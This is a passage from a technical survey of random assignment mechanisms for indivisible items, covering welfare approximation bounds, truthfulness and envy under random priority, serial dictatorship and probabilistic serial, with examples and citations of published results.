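When v is small compared with n, the right side is about 1 + v²/(2n), nearly the same as the welfare in the instance with identical rankings. For 100 agents, random priority guarantees at least 12.8 per cent of the best total by this formula, whatever v is, while no ordinal rule can guarantee more than 13.6 per cent. For 10,000 agents the figures are 1.40 and 1.41 per cent. In large groups with unit-range values, random priority's guarantee is therefore almost exactly the best possible for an ordinal rule, including the constant.

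The square root also appears in voting, where a group picks one alternative for everybody. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) reports that when there are m alternatives and each voter's values sum to one, no randomized voting rule based on rankings can guarantee a share of the maximum welfare of larger order than 1/√m.

### An instance against every truthful rule

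Identical rankings do not trouble a rule that asks for values, because the flexible agents' reports differ from everyone else's. The difficulty for such a rule is that other agents can submit the same reports. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues exploit this with an instance built around specialists:

- There are k *specialists*. Each values its own item at 1. These k items are the contested ones.
- The other n − k agents form a *crowd*. Each of them values item 1, which is nobody's special item, at 1, and values each contested item at a small number m.
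- A specialist values item 1 and the other specialists' items at m. Nobody attaches any real value to the remaining items.

The best matching gives every specialist its item and gives item 1 to someone in the crowd, for a total of k + 1. A rule could get close to this total only if it gave specialists their items with high probability, but then members of the crowd would gain by posing as specialists.

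To see how low this keeps a specialist's chance, consider the specialist for some item and call its chance of getting that item p. Now suppose that this agent really has the crowd's values. If it is honest, it is one of n − k + 1 agents with the same report, so its chance of any item is at most 1/(n − k + 1). Its values add up to 1 + km, so honesty is worth at most (1 + km)/(n − k + 1). If it poses as the specialist, the reports are exactly those of the original instance. It then gets the contested item with probability p, which is worth at least pm to it. A truthful rule must make honesty at least as good as posing, so pm ≤ (1 + km)/(n − k + 1), and therefore

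p ≤ (1/m + k)/(n − k + 1).

The same cap applies to the genuine specialist, because the rule has no way to tell it from an impostor.

The welfare bound follows item by item. Item 1 adds at most 1. A contested item adds 1 if its specialist gets it and at most m otherwise, so it adds at most p + m in expectation. The total is at most

1 + k(p + m).

The choice of m involves a trade-off. If m is large, contested items are worth a good deal even to members of the crowd. If m is small, members of the crowd have little to gain from a contested item and would give up their chance of item 1 by posing as specialists, so the rule can treat specialists better.

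Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues set k just below √n and m near 2/k, again with small steps to keep the rankings strict. For n = 10,000 there are 99 specialists, and the crowd's values for the contested items run from about 0.02 down to 0.01. With generous rounding, the proof caps each specialist's chance at about 4 per cent. The total is therefore at most about 8, while the best matching yields at least 99. In general, the proof limits every truthful rule to at most 16/√n of the best total.

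Using m = 1/√n and much smaller steps halves the first of these totals. With 10,000 agents, 99 specialists and m = 0.01, p is at most (100 + 99)/9,902, or about 2 per cent. Contested items given to specialists then add about 2, those given to others add at most 1, and item 1 adds 1. The total is about 4 out of a possible 100. For large n, truthful rules are limited to about 4/√n of the maximum welfare.

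| Agents | Random priority guarantees at least | No ordinal rule can guarantee more than | No truthful rule can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 1.40% | 1.41% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.141% | 0.141% | 0.40% |

All the figures in the table are for unit-range values. They show that a truthful rule cannot change the order of the guarantee by asking for values, but they do not rule out an improvement by a constant factor of up to about 2.8.

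### Unit-sum valuations

The instance with identical rankings gives a weaker limit under unit-sum. An agent's j-th favourite item is worth at most 1/j, because the j best items are each worth at least as much as the j-th and their values add up to no more than 1. If everyone ranks the items alike, the best total is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 agents. The uniform lottery yields exactly 1, which is at least 10 per cent of the best total for that many agents.

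Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues therefore divide the agents into √n groups of √n agents. With 100 agents there are ten groups of ten, and only the first ten items matter. Everyone in group i ranks item i first, then the other nine of these items, then the rest. Nine members of each group value all ten items at about 0.1, while the tenth, a specialist, puts almost all its value on item i.

Since all members of a group submit the same ranking, an anonymous ordinal rule gives each group's specialist at most a 1/10 chance of its item. The ten specialists therefore get a total value of at most about 1. The other agents value each of the ten items at only 0.1, so they also get at most about 1 in total. The best matching gives every specialist its item, for a total of about 10. In general, this instance limits ordinal rules to about 2/√n of the best total under unit-sum.

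Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues adapt the specialists' instance to limit truthful rules under unit-sum. They divide all the small values by ten and assign the rest of each agent's total of 1 to its favourite item. This weakens the constant in the limit but doesn't change its order.

Simpler valuations, which Christodoulou and colleagues use for a related result, give a sharper limit. Each of k specialists values only its own item, at 1. The other n − k agents value each of the k contested items at 1/k and nothing else. If a specialist had the crowd's values, honesty would be worth at most 1/(n − k + 1) to it, and posing as a specialist at least p/k. A truthful rule must therefore keep p at or below k/(n − k + 1), and the total is at most

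1 + k²/(n − k + 1).

With k = √n, this is about 2 out of a possible √n. The constant is smaller than under unit-range because the crowd no longer needs a favourite item worth 1, which in the unit-range instance adds to the total and makes posing less attractive.

Christodoulou and colleagues assume a *safe strategy* instead of truthfulness. This means that every agent has a report that guarantees it a lottery at least as good as a uniform draw from all the items. Honest reporting is a safe strategy under random priority. Every ordinal rule under which no agent prefers another's lottery also offers a safe strategy.

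A uniform draw is worth 1/n to each member of the crowd, and a contested item is worth 1/k, so each must have at least a k/n chance of getting a contested item. Together, the n − k members of the crowd take at least k(n − k)/n of these items on average. That leaves at most k²/n for the specialists, so total welfare is at most 1 + k²/n. In this version, the loss comes from a minimal fairness requirement, which entitles many nearly indifferent agents to their share of items that a few others badly want.

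### A limit for each size of the best total

Adamczyk and colleagues prove that when values need only lie between 0 and 1, no truthful rule can guarantee a total of more than about v²/n, whatever the size v of the best total.

Their instance consists of v blocks, each with n/v agents and n/v items. In each block only one item has any value. One agent values it at 1, and the others value it at a tiny ε. The best matching gives each of these items to the agent who values it at 1, for a total value of v.

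If everyone in a block valued the item at ε, an anonymous rule would give it to each of them with probability at most v/n. As in the first section's argument about values without a common scale, a truthful rule cannot give an agent a better chance for reporting a higher value. Each block therefore yields welfare of at most about v/n, and all v blocks yield at most about v²/n.

Random priority guarantees v²/(e·n) in this setting, so for any best total v, no truthful rule can guarantee more than about 2.7 times as much. When v is small compared with n, the sharper bound for random priority is about v²/(2n), and the factor falls to 2. For example, with 10,000 agents and a best total of 100, random priority guarantees about 0.5, and no truthful rule can guarantee more than about 1.

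This instance does not apply to normalised values, since both unit-range and unit-sum exclude an agent who values one item at ε and all the others at 0. For this reason, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe their limits as more general. Normalising does help, since under unit-range random priority secures a total of about 1.5 with the same 10,000 agents and best total of 100.

### What the limits leave open

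For large groups, the best possible guarantee is known up to a constant factor. Under unit-range, random priority guarantees 1.41/√n, and no truthful rule can guarantee more than 4/√n. Under unit-sum, random priority guarantees about 0.71/√n, and no ordinal or truthful rule can guarantee more than about 2/√n. In both cases the limit is about 2.8 times what random priority guarantees. An organiser with 10,000 agents would care about a rule that nearly tripled the guarantee, even though it would still be only a few per cent.

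The limits in the published theorems are uninformative for small groups. The bound of 16/√n on truthful rules, for example, exceeds 1 for fewer than 256 agents. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues analyse three agents directly and find that a truthful rule using reported values guarantees 0.699 of the best total under unit-range, compared with 2/3 for the best ordinal rule. They think computer-assisted calculations might cover four agents but would be difficult for larger groups. They also ask whether random priority has exactly the best ratio among ordinal rules for every n. The improved guarantee above gives only an approximate answer, for large n.

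Neither instance limits a rule that uses values and is not truthful, such as choosing the matching with the highest reported total. But agents can gain by lying to such a rule, and Christodoulou and colleagues prove that, under any rule, welfare in the worst equilibrium can fall to a share of order 1/√n of the maximum.

If agents can be trusted to answer honestly, even coarse information about values helps. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (Latifian and Voudouris, 2024) studies rules that ask each agent which items it values above certain thresholds, under unit-sum. With t thresholds, the best share a random rule can guarantee is of order 1/n^(1/(t+1)). One threshold gives 1/√n, the same order as a full ranking. Two thresholds give 1/n^(1/3), which for a million agents is of the order of 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

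The exponent reflects how much information about values the thresholds hide. They divide the range from 1/n to 1 into t + 1 bands, and a rule can't distinguish values within a band. The loss is at least of the order of the ratio between the top and bottom of the widest band. If the thresholds are spaced so that every band has the same ratio, that ratio is n^(1/(t+1)).

The proof also avoids permuting the agents' names. Once the agents have answered, the rule's chance of giving each item to each agent is fixed. Averaged over all pairings of the n agents with the n items, the chances of the n pairs add up to 1, so in some pairing they add up to at most 1. In the simplest case, where no agent reports any item above the lowest threshold, each agent can have a value equal to that threshold for the item it is paired with and a value of about 1/n for every other item. The best matching then gives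 all n agents their high-value item, while the rule does so for at most one agent on average.

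## Serial dictatorship and other truthful rules based on rankings

In a large group with unit-range values, no ordinal rule can guarantee a noticeably larger share of the best possible total value than random priority does. Another truthful ordinal rule might still be simpler or fairer, or do better on the instances that arise in practice. The simplest candidate drops the lottery and lets agents pick in a fixed order, such as by seniority.

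### A fixed picking order

Suppose agent 1 values item 1 at 1, item n at almost 1 and every other item at 0. Each agent i from 2 on values item i − 1 at 1 and every other item at or near 0, ranking item i second and item n third. The best matching gives item n to agent 1 and item i − 1 to every other agent i, for a total value of almost n.

If the agents pick in the order 1 to n, agent 1 takes item 1. Agent 2 wanted that item and settles for item 2, which agent 3 wanted, and so on. Only agent 1 ends up with anything it values, so the total value is about 1.

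A random order usually breaks this chain early. Agent 2 loses item 1 only if agent 1 picks before it, which has probability 1/2. Agent 3 loses item 2 only if agent 2 has already lost item 1 and also picks before agent 3, so agents 1, 2 and 3 must pick in that order, which has probability 1/6. In general, agent i loses its favourite with probability 1/i!. The expected number of agents who lose their favourite is 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + …, which is below e − 2, or about 0.72. With 100 agents, random priority therefore yields about 99.3, compared with 1 for the fixed order.

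Under unit-range, the first agent to pick always gets an item worth 1, and the best total is at most n. A fixed order therefore has an approximation ratio of exactly 1/n, no better than a blind draw. Every fixed order has this ratio, because the same instance with the agents renamed gives the same result.

### Deterministic rules of any kind

Every deterministic ordinal rule has this weakness, whether or not it is truthful. Suppose all agents rank the items in the same order, from 1 to n. The agent who gets item 1 may value only that item, and the agent who gets item j, for j > 1, may value items 1 to j − 1 at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. The rule's total is then about 1, but moving everyone except the agent with item 1 up one item would yield almost n − 1. No deterministic ordinal rule can therefore guarantee more than 1/(n − 1) of the best total under unit-range.

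Under unit-sum, the limit is far lower. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Few Queries Go a Long Way* that the best share a deterministic ordinal rule can guarantee is of order 1/n². Any rule that always gives at least one agent its favourite item achieves a share of at least 1/n², because that item is worth at least 1/n to the agent and the best total is at most n.

To show that no rule can do much better, they divide the agents into pairs. All agents rank the same item first, and the two members of each pair share a second choice that is peculiar to that pair. Once the rule has produced a matching, the adversary fills in the values:

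- The agent who got the common favourite values all items equally, at 1/n.
- An agent who got its second choice puts its whole value of 1 on the common favourite.
- Everyone else values its first and second choices at 1/2 each.

The rule achieves a total value of 1/n. A better matching gives each pair's second choice to the member who did not get it under the rule, and in all pairs but at most one, that agent values it at 1/2. With 100 agents, the rule yields 0.01 and the better matching yields at least 24.5, so the rule achieves at most about 0.04 per cent of the best possible total.

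| | Unit-range | Unit-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic ordinal rule | between 1/n and 1/(n − 1) | of order 1/n² |
| Blind draw | 1/n | 1/n |
| Random priority, large n | about 1.41/√n | at least about 0.71/√n |

Under unit-sum, an organiser who doesn't use a lottery can therefore guarantee less welfare than one who assigns items at random and ignores preferences. Random assignment has the better guarantee only because the adversary must fix the values before the draw. On most instances, a fixed picking order would do better.

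Deterministic truthful rules can also do much worse than random priority when the aim is to keep agents close to their items. Here, agents and items are points in space, and a rule's distortion is the total distance between agents and their assigned items, divided by the smallest possible total. *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (2026) proves that every deterministic, truthful and efficient rule has a distortion of at least 2^n − 1, which is also the distortion of a fixed picking order. Random priority's distortion is at most of order n.

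### Why truthfulness leads back to a picking order

Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that serial dictatorships are the only deterministic rules that are truthful, neutral and non-bossy. A rule is *neutral* if renaming the items changes nothing except their names in the outcome. It is *non-bossy* if no agent can change another agent's item without changing its own.

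A short proof starts with an agent who changes its ranking without moving any new item above the one it holds. Under a truthful rule the agent keeps its item, because otherwise it could gain by lying. If it received an item it now ranks higher, it must have ranked that item higher before too, and would have gained by reporting the new ranking. If it received an item it now ranks lower, it would gain by reporting the old ranking. Since the rule is non-bossy, the other agents also keep their items.

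When all agents submit the same ranking, the rule gives the top item to some agent, the next item to another, and so on. Because the rule is neutral, this sequence of agents is the same whichever ranking they share, so it defines a picking order.

For any set of rankings, let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the items the agents would take if they picked in that order. If everyone ranked the items x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the rule would give each agent the same item. Suppose the agents then switch to their true rankings one at a time. The agent who takes xⱼ prefers only items that were already taken, all of which the common ranking also placed above xⱼ. No switch moves a new item above the agent's own, so the outcome never changes, and the rule gives the same result as the picking order.

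Lotteries add little if the organiser insists on ex-ante efficiency. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (Heo, Manjunath and Alva, 2026) studies ordinal rules that are truthful, neutral, non-bossy and *boundedly invariant*, and whose lotteries are ex-ante efficient for every set of values consistent with the rankings. Bounded invariance means that an agent who reorders only the items below some item does not affect anyone's chance of getting that item. The rules that meet all these conditions handle agents one or two at a time. A single agent takes its favourite from what is left, and a pair tosses a possibly weighted coin to decide who goes first.

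This limited use of chance hardly improves the guarantee. When all agents rank the items identically, each agent after the first one or two may value every item handed out before its turn at almost 1 and any item it might receive at almost 0. Such a rule can then achieve a total welfare of only 1, while the best matching achieves at least about n − 2.

### Many rules that become random priority

Dropping neutrality allows deterministic rules that are quite different from a picking order. In *top trading cycles*, each agent starts with one item and points to the agent who holds its favourite. Agents who form a cycle exchange items and leave, and the others repeat the process. The rule is truthful, non-bossy and efficient, but favours agents who start with popular items.

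The natural remedy is to deal out the initial items at random. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, and independently Donald Knuth, proved in the 1990s that this produces exactly the same lottery as random priority. The earlier three-agent example of envy, in which A ranks the items 1, 2, 3, B ranks them 2, 1, 3 and C ranks them 1, 3, 2, illustrates the result:

| Items received by A, B, C | Picking orders | Initial items of A, B, C |
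|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | ABC, ACB, BAC | 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; 2, 1, 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | BCA, CBA | 3, 1, 2; 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | CAB | 2, 3, 1 |

For instance, if A, B and C start with items 2, 1 and 3, A and B trade and both get their favourites. For each matching, the number of initial deals that lead to it equals the number of picking orders that lead to it.

Sophie Bade later extended the equivalence to every deterministic rule that is truthful, non-bossy and efficient, as Basteck (2025) recounts in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*. Randomly shuffling the agents' names in any such rule yields random priority. An organiser who designs an elaborate trading scheme of this kind and then shuffles the names for fairness therefore gets the same expected total on every instance as with a random picking order.

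### Which properties single out random priority

Random priority is truthful and ex-post efficient, and it gives agents with identical rankings identical lotteries, a property known as *equal treatment of equals*. Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved in 2001 that no other rule has all three properties when there are three agents and three items. Whether this held for larger groups remained open for more than two decades.

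Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, showed that random priority is not always the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, have since settled every case in which agents find all items acceptable. Random priority is the only rule with all three properties if there are at most three agents, with any number of items, or if there are four agents and four items. In all other cases with at least two items, other rules have them too. With equal numbers of agents and items, random priority is therefore unique only when there are at most four of each.

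To build the alternatives, Ben Zaquen and Holzman start with a truthful and efficient rule that becomes random priority when they shuffle the agents' names. They change its outcomes for a small family of rankings, while keeping it truthful and efficient, and then shuffle the names. The result differs from random priority because of those changes.

Such an alternative could produce higher total welfare on some instances, but it cannot improve the worst case much, because the previous section's limit of about 1.41/√n under unit-range applies to every ordinal rule.

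Basteck and Ehlers also prove that no truthful and boundedly invariant rule dominates random priority, meaning that no such rule gives every agent at least as good a lottery on every instance and some agent a better one. Random priority is boundedly invariant because the order in which an agent ranks the items below a given item matters only once that item is gone. The result does not rule out a rule that raises total welfare by making some agents better off at the expense of others.

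Three further results show which extra requirements restore uniqueness:

- Basteck replaces truthfulness with *probabilistic monotonicity*. If a matching moves up, or at least not down, in every agent's ranking, its probability must not fall. Together with ex-post efficiency and equal treatment, this leaves only random priority.
- Basteck also proves that truthfulness is enough when combined with a form of non-bossiness. If an agent swaps two neighbouring items in its ranking and its chance of some item stays the same, the chance of each complete matching in which it gets that item must stay the same too.
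- Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, require the rule to be *obviously strategy-proof*. Whenever an agent has to act, the worst result it can get by being honest must be at least as good as the best result it can get by doing anything else. They prove that random priority is the only efficient rule of this kind that treats all agents symmetrically.

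Whether the procedure is obviously strategy-proof depends on how the organiser runs it. An agent who picks in person can see that taking its favourite remaining item is best. If agents submit rankings in advance, honesty is still optimal, but an agent has to reason about the possible orders to work this out, so the procedure is no longer obviously strategy-proof.

Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that adding bounded invariance does not restore uniqueness, and that uniqueness still fails in large enough groups when a version of non-bossiness is added as well. They work with each agent's chances of getting each item, whereas Basteck's condition constrains the lottery over whole matchings.

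Ben Zaquen and Holzman list several other ways of strengthening the three original properties that leave no rule, not even random priority. No truthful rule with equal treatment is ordinally efficient with four or more agents, or ex-ante efficient with three or more. Replacing equal treatment with freedom from envy also leaves no rule.

### How much envy random priority allows

In the three-agent example above, if item 2 is worth 0.9 to A, then A values B's lottery at 0.75 and its own at 0.65, a ratio of about 1.15. As A's value for item 2 rises towards 1, its values for the two lotteries approach 5/6 and 4/6, and the ratio approaches 5/4. A almost always gets something it likes when it picks early, but B is more likely to get its favourite item because C ranks that item last.

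The worst possible ratio is √2, about 1.41, and the following example with many agents comes close to it. Agent A values items 1 and 2 at almost 1, slightly preferring item 1, and all other items at 0. Agent B's favourite is item 2. All the other agents share one ranking, with item 1 about 41 per cent of the way down and item 2 last, so they take item 1 after about 41 per cent of the agents have picked.

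A gets item 1 if it picks before then, with probability 0.414. If it picks later but still ahead of B, it takes item 2, with probability 0.586²/2, or about 0.172. Its total chance of getting an item it likes is 0.586. B gets item 2 unless A takes it first, so its chance is 0.828. The ratio of B's chance to A's is 0.828/0.586, or 1.414.

Connor and colleagues proved in July 2026 that the ratio never exceeds √2. They fix two agents and track how the items available to each depend on the two agents' positions among the others. This turns the search for the worst ratio into a continuous optimisation problem. An important step is showing that if one agent moves forward in the order, the first k + 1 agents after the move take every item that the first k agents took before it.

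Under random priority, every agent expects at least 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, of the value it places on any other agent's lottery. This protects individuals but does not guarantee a high total value. A blind draw, for example, creates no envy because everyone gets the same lottery, yet the total can be tiny.

### The price of removing envy

In *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, Basteck and Ehlers (2021) study truthful ordinal rules that always hand out every item and under which no agent could envy another, whatever values lie behind its ranking. Even when all n agents have different favourites, no such rule can guarantee each agent its favourite with a probability above 2/n. Random priority gives every agent its favourite for certain in this case.

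The core of the argument for three agents, A, B and C, starts by supposing that a truthful, envy-free rule always gives an agent its favourite item when both others rank that item last. The target rankings are 2, 3, 1 for A and 1, 2, 3 for both B and C. Two other sets of rankings determine B's and C's chances under the target rankings.

- Start with A ranking 2, 1, 3 and B and C ranking 1, 3, 2. A gets item 2 for certain, and B and C each have half of item 1. If B and C move item 2 above item 3, their chances of item 1 stay at 1/2. All three now rank item 3 last, so each has a 1/3 chance of it, which leaves B and C with 1/6 of item 2 each. If A then moves item 1 to the bottom, its chance of item 2 doesn't change, so neither do theirs. These are the target rankings.
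- Start with A ranking 3, 2, 1 and B and C ranking 2, 1, 3. A gets item 3 for certain, and B and C each have half of item 1. If A moves item 2 to the top, its chance of item 1 stays at 0. All three now rank item 2 first, so each has 1/3 of it, which leaves B and C with 1/6 of item 3 each. If they then move item 1 to the top, their chances of item 3 do not change. These are the target rankings again.

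At the target, B and C therefore each have 1/6 of item 2 and 1/6 of item 3, so each must have 2/3 of item 1. Their shares of item 1 would then total 4/3, which is impossible.

Basteck and Ehlers also give a rule that attains the limit of 2/n. It picks one agent at random, gives that agent its favourite item and distributes the rest blindly. If each of 100 agents values only its own favourite and all the favourites differ, this rule yields a total of 2, while random priority yields 100. The rule's approximation ratio is thus at most 2/n, while random priority's is on the order of 1/√n. Random priority also gives every agent at least as good a lottery on every instance, so using this rule to eliminate envy makes nobody better off. The theorem limits the chance of the least fortunate agent, not the total, so a different envy-free rule might do better on this instance.

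### Items that nobody takes

Agents may also prefer nothing to some of the items, as when a student would rather live off campus than in a particular room. Truthfulness can then also lead to waste. Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, show this for every ordinal rule that is truthful and ex-post efficient and treats equals equally. Under each such rule, there are preferences for which some agent goes without an item with probability at least 1/6, and some item that agent would accept also goes unused with probability at least 1/6.

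Random priority can leave an item unused in some orders and, in others, leave an agent who would accept that item with nothing. Suppose there are four agents and three items, and each agent accepts only two items. In order of preference, A accepts items 1 and 3, B accepts items 2 and 3, and C and D both accept items 2 and 1. In four of the 24 possible orders, A and B have the first two picks and take items 1 and 2, and item 3 goes unused because neither C nor D accepts it. In another four, C or D picks first and A picks last, and the other three agents take everything A would accept. Every realised matching is efficient, because item 3 is never left over in an order where A gets nothing. But if the rule did not also have to be truthful on other rankings, the organiser could raise A's chance of item 3 by 1/6 without hurting anyone.

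The loss in total value is small here. If every acceptable item is worth 1, random priority yields 2.83 out of a possible 3. Basteck and Ehlers prove that random priority's waste never exceeds 1/6 with four agents or three items, so no rule with the same properties has a smaller worst case there. When they measure how much of one item could go to agents left without an item, the minimum is 1/4, which random priority attains with three items. Random deferred acceptance, in which items have randomly drawn priority orders over the agents, wastes slightly less than random priority by the first measure with four agents and three items. But it can produce matchings in which agents would prefer to swap items.

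## Probabilistic serial

Probabilistic serial has agents take portions of items simultaneously, whereas under random priority they take whole items one after another. Each portion becomes the agent's probability of receiving that item. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed this rule and the idea of ordinal efficiency in *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (2001). The rule also uses only rankings, so the limit of order 1/√n on ordinal rules applies to it. Unlike random priority, it is ordinally efficient and envy-free, but it is not truthful.

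### The eating algorithm

Probabilistic serial treats each item as one unit of food. Starting at time 0, every agent eats its favourite item at a speed of one unit of food per unit of time. When an item runs out, the agents who were eating it move on to their favourite item that has not run out. At time 1 each agent has eaten one unit, and the n agents have finished all n items.

The amount of item j that agent i has eaten becomes agent i's probability of receiving it. Each row and column of the resulting table adds up to 1, so the organiser can use the procedure from the first section to find a lottery over matchings that produces these probabilities.

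Bogomolnaia and Moulin's example uses the same rankings as the four-agent example in the first section. W and X rank the items 1, 2, 3, 4, and Y and Z rank them 2, 1, 4, 3. W and X start on item 1, and Y and Z start on item 2. Both items run out at time 1/2. W and X then share item 3, which they prefer to item 4, and Y and Z share item 4. Each agent ends up with half of its first choice and half of its third.

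Under random priority, the first two agents to pick always take items 1 and 2. In a third of the orders these two agents have the same ranking, so the one who picks second gets only its second choice. The last two agents then also share a ranking, and the very last one gets its fourth choice. Each agent's chances are:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
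| Probabilistic serial | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |

Compared with random priority, probabilistic serial gives each of the four agents a better chance of its first choice, the same chance of getting one of its top two, and a better chance of getting one of its top three. All four therefore prefer it whatever their values. The gain in expected value is one twelfth of the drop in value from the first choice to the second, plus one twelfth of the drop from the third to the fourth. An agent with values of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 expects 0.70 under probabilistic serial and 0.63 under random priority.

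Yet every matching that random priority produces is efficient, as the second section showed. The beneficial trade here is between two draws. X would give up its chance of item 2 when W and X pick first in exchange for a chance of item 1 when Y and Z pick first. Ex-post efficiency is judged separately for each matching, so it doesn't account for trades between draws.

### Why the result is ordinally efficient and envy-free

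Suppose another table gave every agent at least as high a chance of getting one of its k favorite items, for every k, and gave some agent a higher chance for some k. Some agent would then have a smaller chance of some item than in the original table, and to make up for this it would need a larger chance of an item it prefers. Another agent must then have a smaller chance of that second item, and so a larger chance of a third item that it prefers to the second, and so on.

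Each agent in this chain ate some of the item it is giving up, although it prefers the item it is gaining. The preferred item must therefore have run out before the agent turned to the other one, so each item in the chain ran out earlier than the one before it. The chain can't continue forever with only n items, so no such table exists. The argument does not depend on how fast the agents eat. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that varying the eating speeds produces every ordinally efficient table, and no others.

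No agent envies another's lottery. For every k, an agent eats only its top k items until the last of them runs out, and no other agent can eat more of those items in the same time. The agent is therefore at least as likely to receive one of those k items as any other agent is, so it likes its own lottery at least as much as any other agent's, whatever its values.

According to *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2025), probabilistic serial is the only rule that is ordinally efficient, envy-free and boundedly invariant. The algorithm as described needs strict rankings, but *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* (Katta and Sethuraman, 2004) extends it to agents who are indifferent between some items.

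### An instance where random priority does slightly better

Probabilistic serial does not always improve on random priority. In the three-agent example of envy from the second section, A values the items at 1, 0.9 and 0, B at 0.9, 1 and 0, and C at 1, 0 and 0.9. A and C start on item 1 and finish it at time 1/2, while B eats half of item 2 alone. A then joins B on item 2, which they finish at time 3/4, while C eats item 3. All three then share the rest of item 3.

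| | Random priority | Probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.650 | 0.725 |
| Agent B | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Agent C | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Total | 2.433 | 2.425 |

A no longer envies B, because it values B's chances at only 0.675. But B loses more than A gains, so the total falls slightly. Bhalgat and colleagues note that each rule beats the other on some instances.

### How much an agent can gain by lying

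In the same example, B can do better by lying. If it claims to rank the items 1, 2, 3, all three agents eat item 1 first and finish it at time 1/3. A and B then split item 2 equally, and B ends up with 1/3 of item 1, 1/2 of item 2 and 1/6 of item 3. This is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 to B, compared with 0.75 if it reports truthfully. B gains because no other agent eats item 2 until item 1 is gone, so B can take a share of the more contested item 1 first.

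The lie lowers B's chance of its favourite item from 3/4 to 1/2 and raises its chance of getting one of its top two from 3/4 to 5/6. B benefits only if item 1 is worth more than 0.75 to it. According to Bhalgat and colleagues, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that probabilistic serial is weakly truthful, meaning that no lie can give an agent a lottery that is better for it whatever its values. With four or more agents, no ordinally efficient rule with equal treatment can be fully truthful.

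Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020) proved in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* that when there are no more items than agents, lying cannot raise an agent's expected value by a factor of more than 1.5, even if the agent knows everyone else's ranking and finds the best possible lie. A journal version with a fourth author followed under the same title (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

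The proof first shows that the worst case has values close to 0 or 1. Let T be the time when the last item the agent likes runs out. An honest agent eats liked items until T, so its expected value is about T. An agent that lies can also eat liked items only while they last, and they last longest if it eats nothing. The agent's gain from lying is therefore limited by how long the liked items would last without it.

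- If T is below 1/2, at least two other agents must be eating each liked item when it runs out, because two agents alone need time 1/2 to finish an item. Without the agent, these others could eat its portion in at most half the time the agent took. The liked items then last until 1.5T at most.
- If T is at least 2/3, the bound is immediate, because no agent's expected value can exceed 1.
- For T between 1/2 and 2/3, the proof needs a finer analysis of the one liked item that the agent may share with a single other agent.

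An example with 100 agents comes close to the bound. Agents 1 and 2 rank the items from 1 to 100, and the other 98 agents rank them from 2 to 100 with item 1 last. Agent 1 values items 1 to 49 at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. If agent 1 is honest, it shares item 1 with agent 2 until time 1/2. By then the other items it likes are gone, so its expected value is 0.5. If it instead ranks item 1 just after items 2 to 49, it eats those items with the other 98 agents until time 0.485. It then splits what remains of item 1 with agent 2, who has been eating that item alone. Its expected value is about 0.74, or 1.48 times what it gets by being honest.

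Typical gains seem to be much smaller. Wang and colleagues simulated groups of 8 to 20 agents, with 10,000 instances for each size, and tried every order in which the liar could list the items it likes. The best lie raised the liar's expected value by 2 to 6 per cent on average. The simulations drew each ranking independently and uniformly, unlike the rankings in a hall of residence where most students want the same few rooms. Finding the best lie is also computationally hard in general, and participants in an experiment by David Hugh-Jones and colleagues did not manipulate the rule optimally.

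The bound is weaker if there are more items than agents and the agents keep eating until everything is gone. Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *Bounding the Incentive Ratio of the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, prove that the largest possible factor is then 2 − 1/2^(n−1) for n agents, which is 1.5 for two agents and approaches 2 as n grows.

### The guarantee for total welfare

*Tight social welfare approximation of probabilistic serial* (Zhang, 2022) proves that the rule's approximation ratio is of order 1/√n, the same as random priority's. This result assumes that agents report honestly, but Christodoulou and colleagues show that a guarantee of the same order holds in equilibrium.

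A timing argument gives the lower bound. By time t, the n agents have eaten n·t units, so the k-th item to run out does so no earlier than time k/n. Until an item runs out, every agent eats only things it likes at least as much as that item.

Suppose that, in a matching with the highest total value, v, an agent's target is worth w to it and is the k-th item to run out. Under unit-range, the agent eats its favourite item, worth 1, until time 1/n, because nothing can run out before then. From time 1/n to k/n, it eats items worth at least w. Its expected value is therefore at least 1/n + w(k − 1)/n.

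Adding this up over all agents gives the lowest total when the most valuable targets are the first to run out. If v is a whole number, the total is then at least

1 + v(v − 1)/(2n).

Any anonymous ordinal rule achieves exactly this welfare on the third section's instance with identical rankings, where the best total is nearly v. Non-integer values of v do not give a lower share. Probabilistic serial therefore has the best approximation ratio of any ordinal rule under unit-range, for every n. The ratio is 2/3 for three agents. For 100 agents it is 13.6 per cent, compared with the 12.8 per cent guarantee derived earlier for random priority.

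By the same timing argument, the total under unit-sum is at least v²/(2n). It is also at least 1, because no agent envies another, so each gets at least the average of its values, which is 1/n. Together these bounds guarantee a share of at least 1/√(2n), or about 0.71/√n.

### The guarantee for Nash welfare

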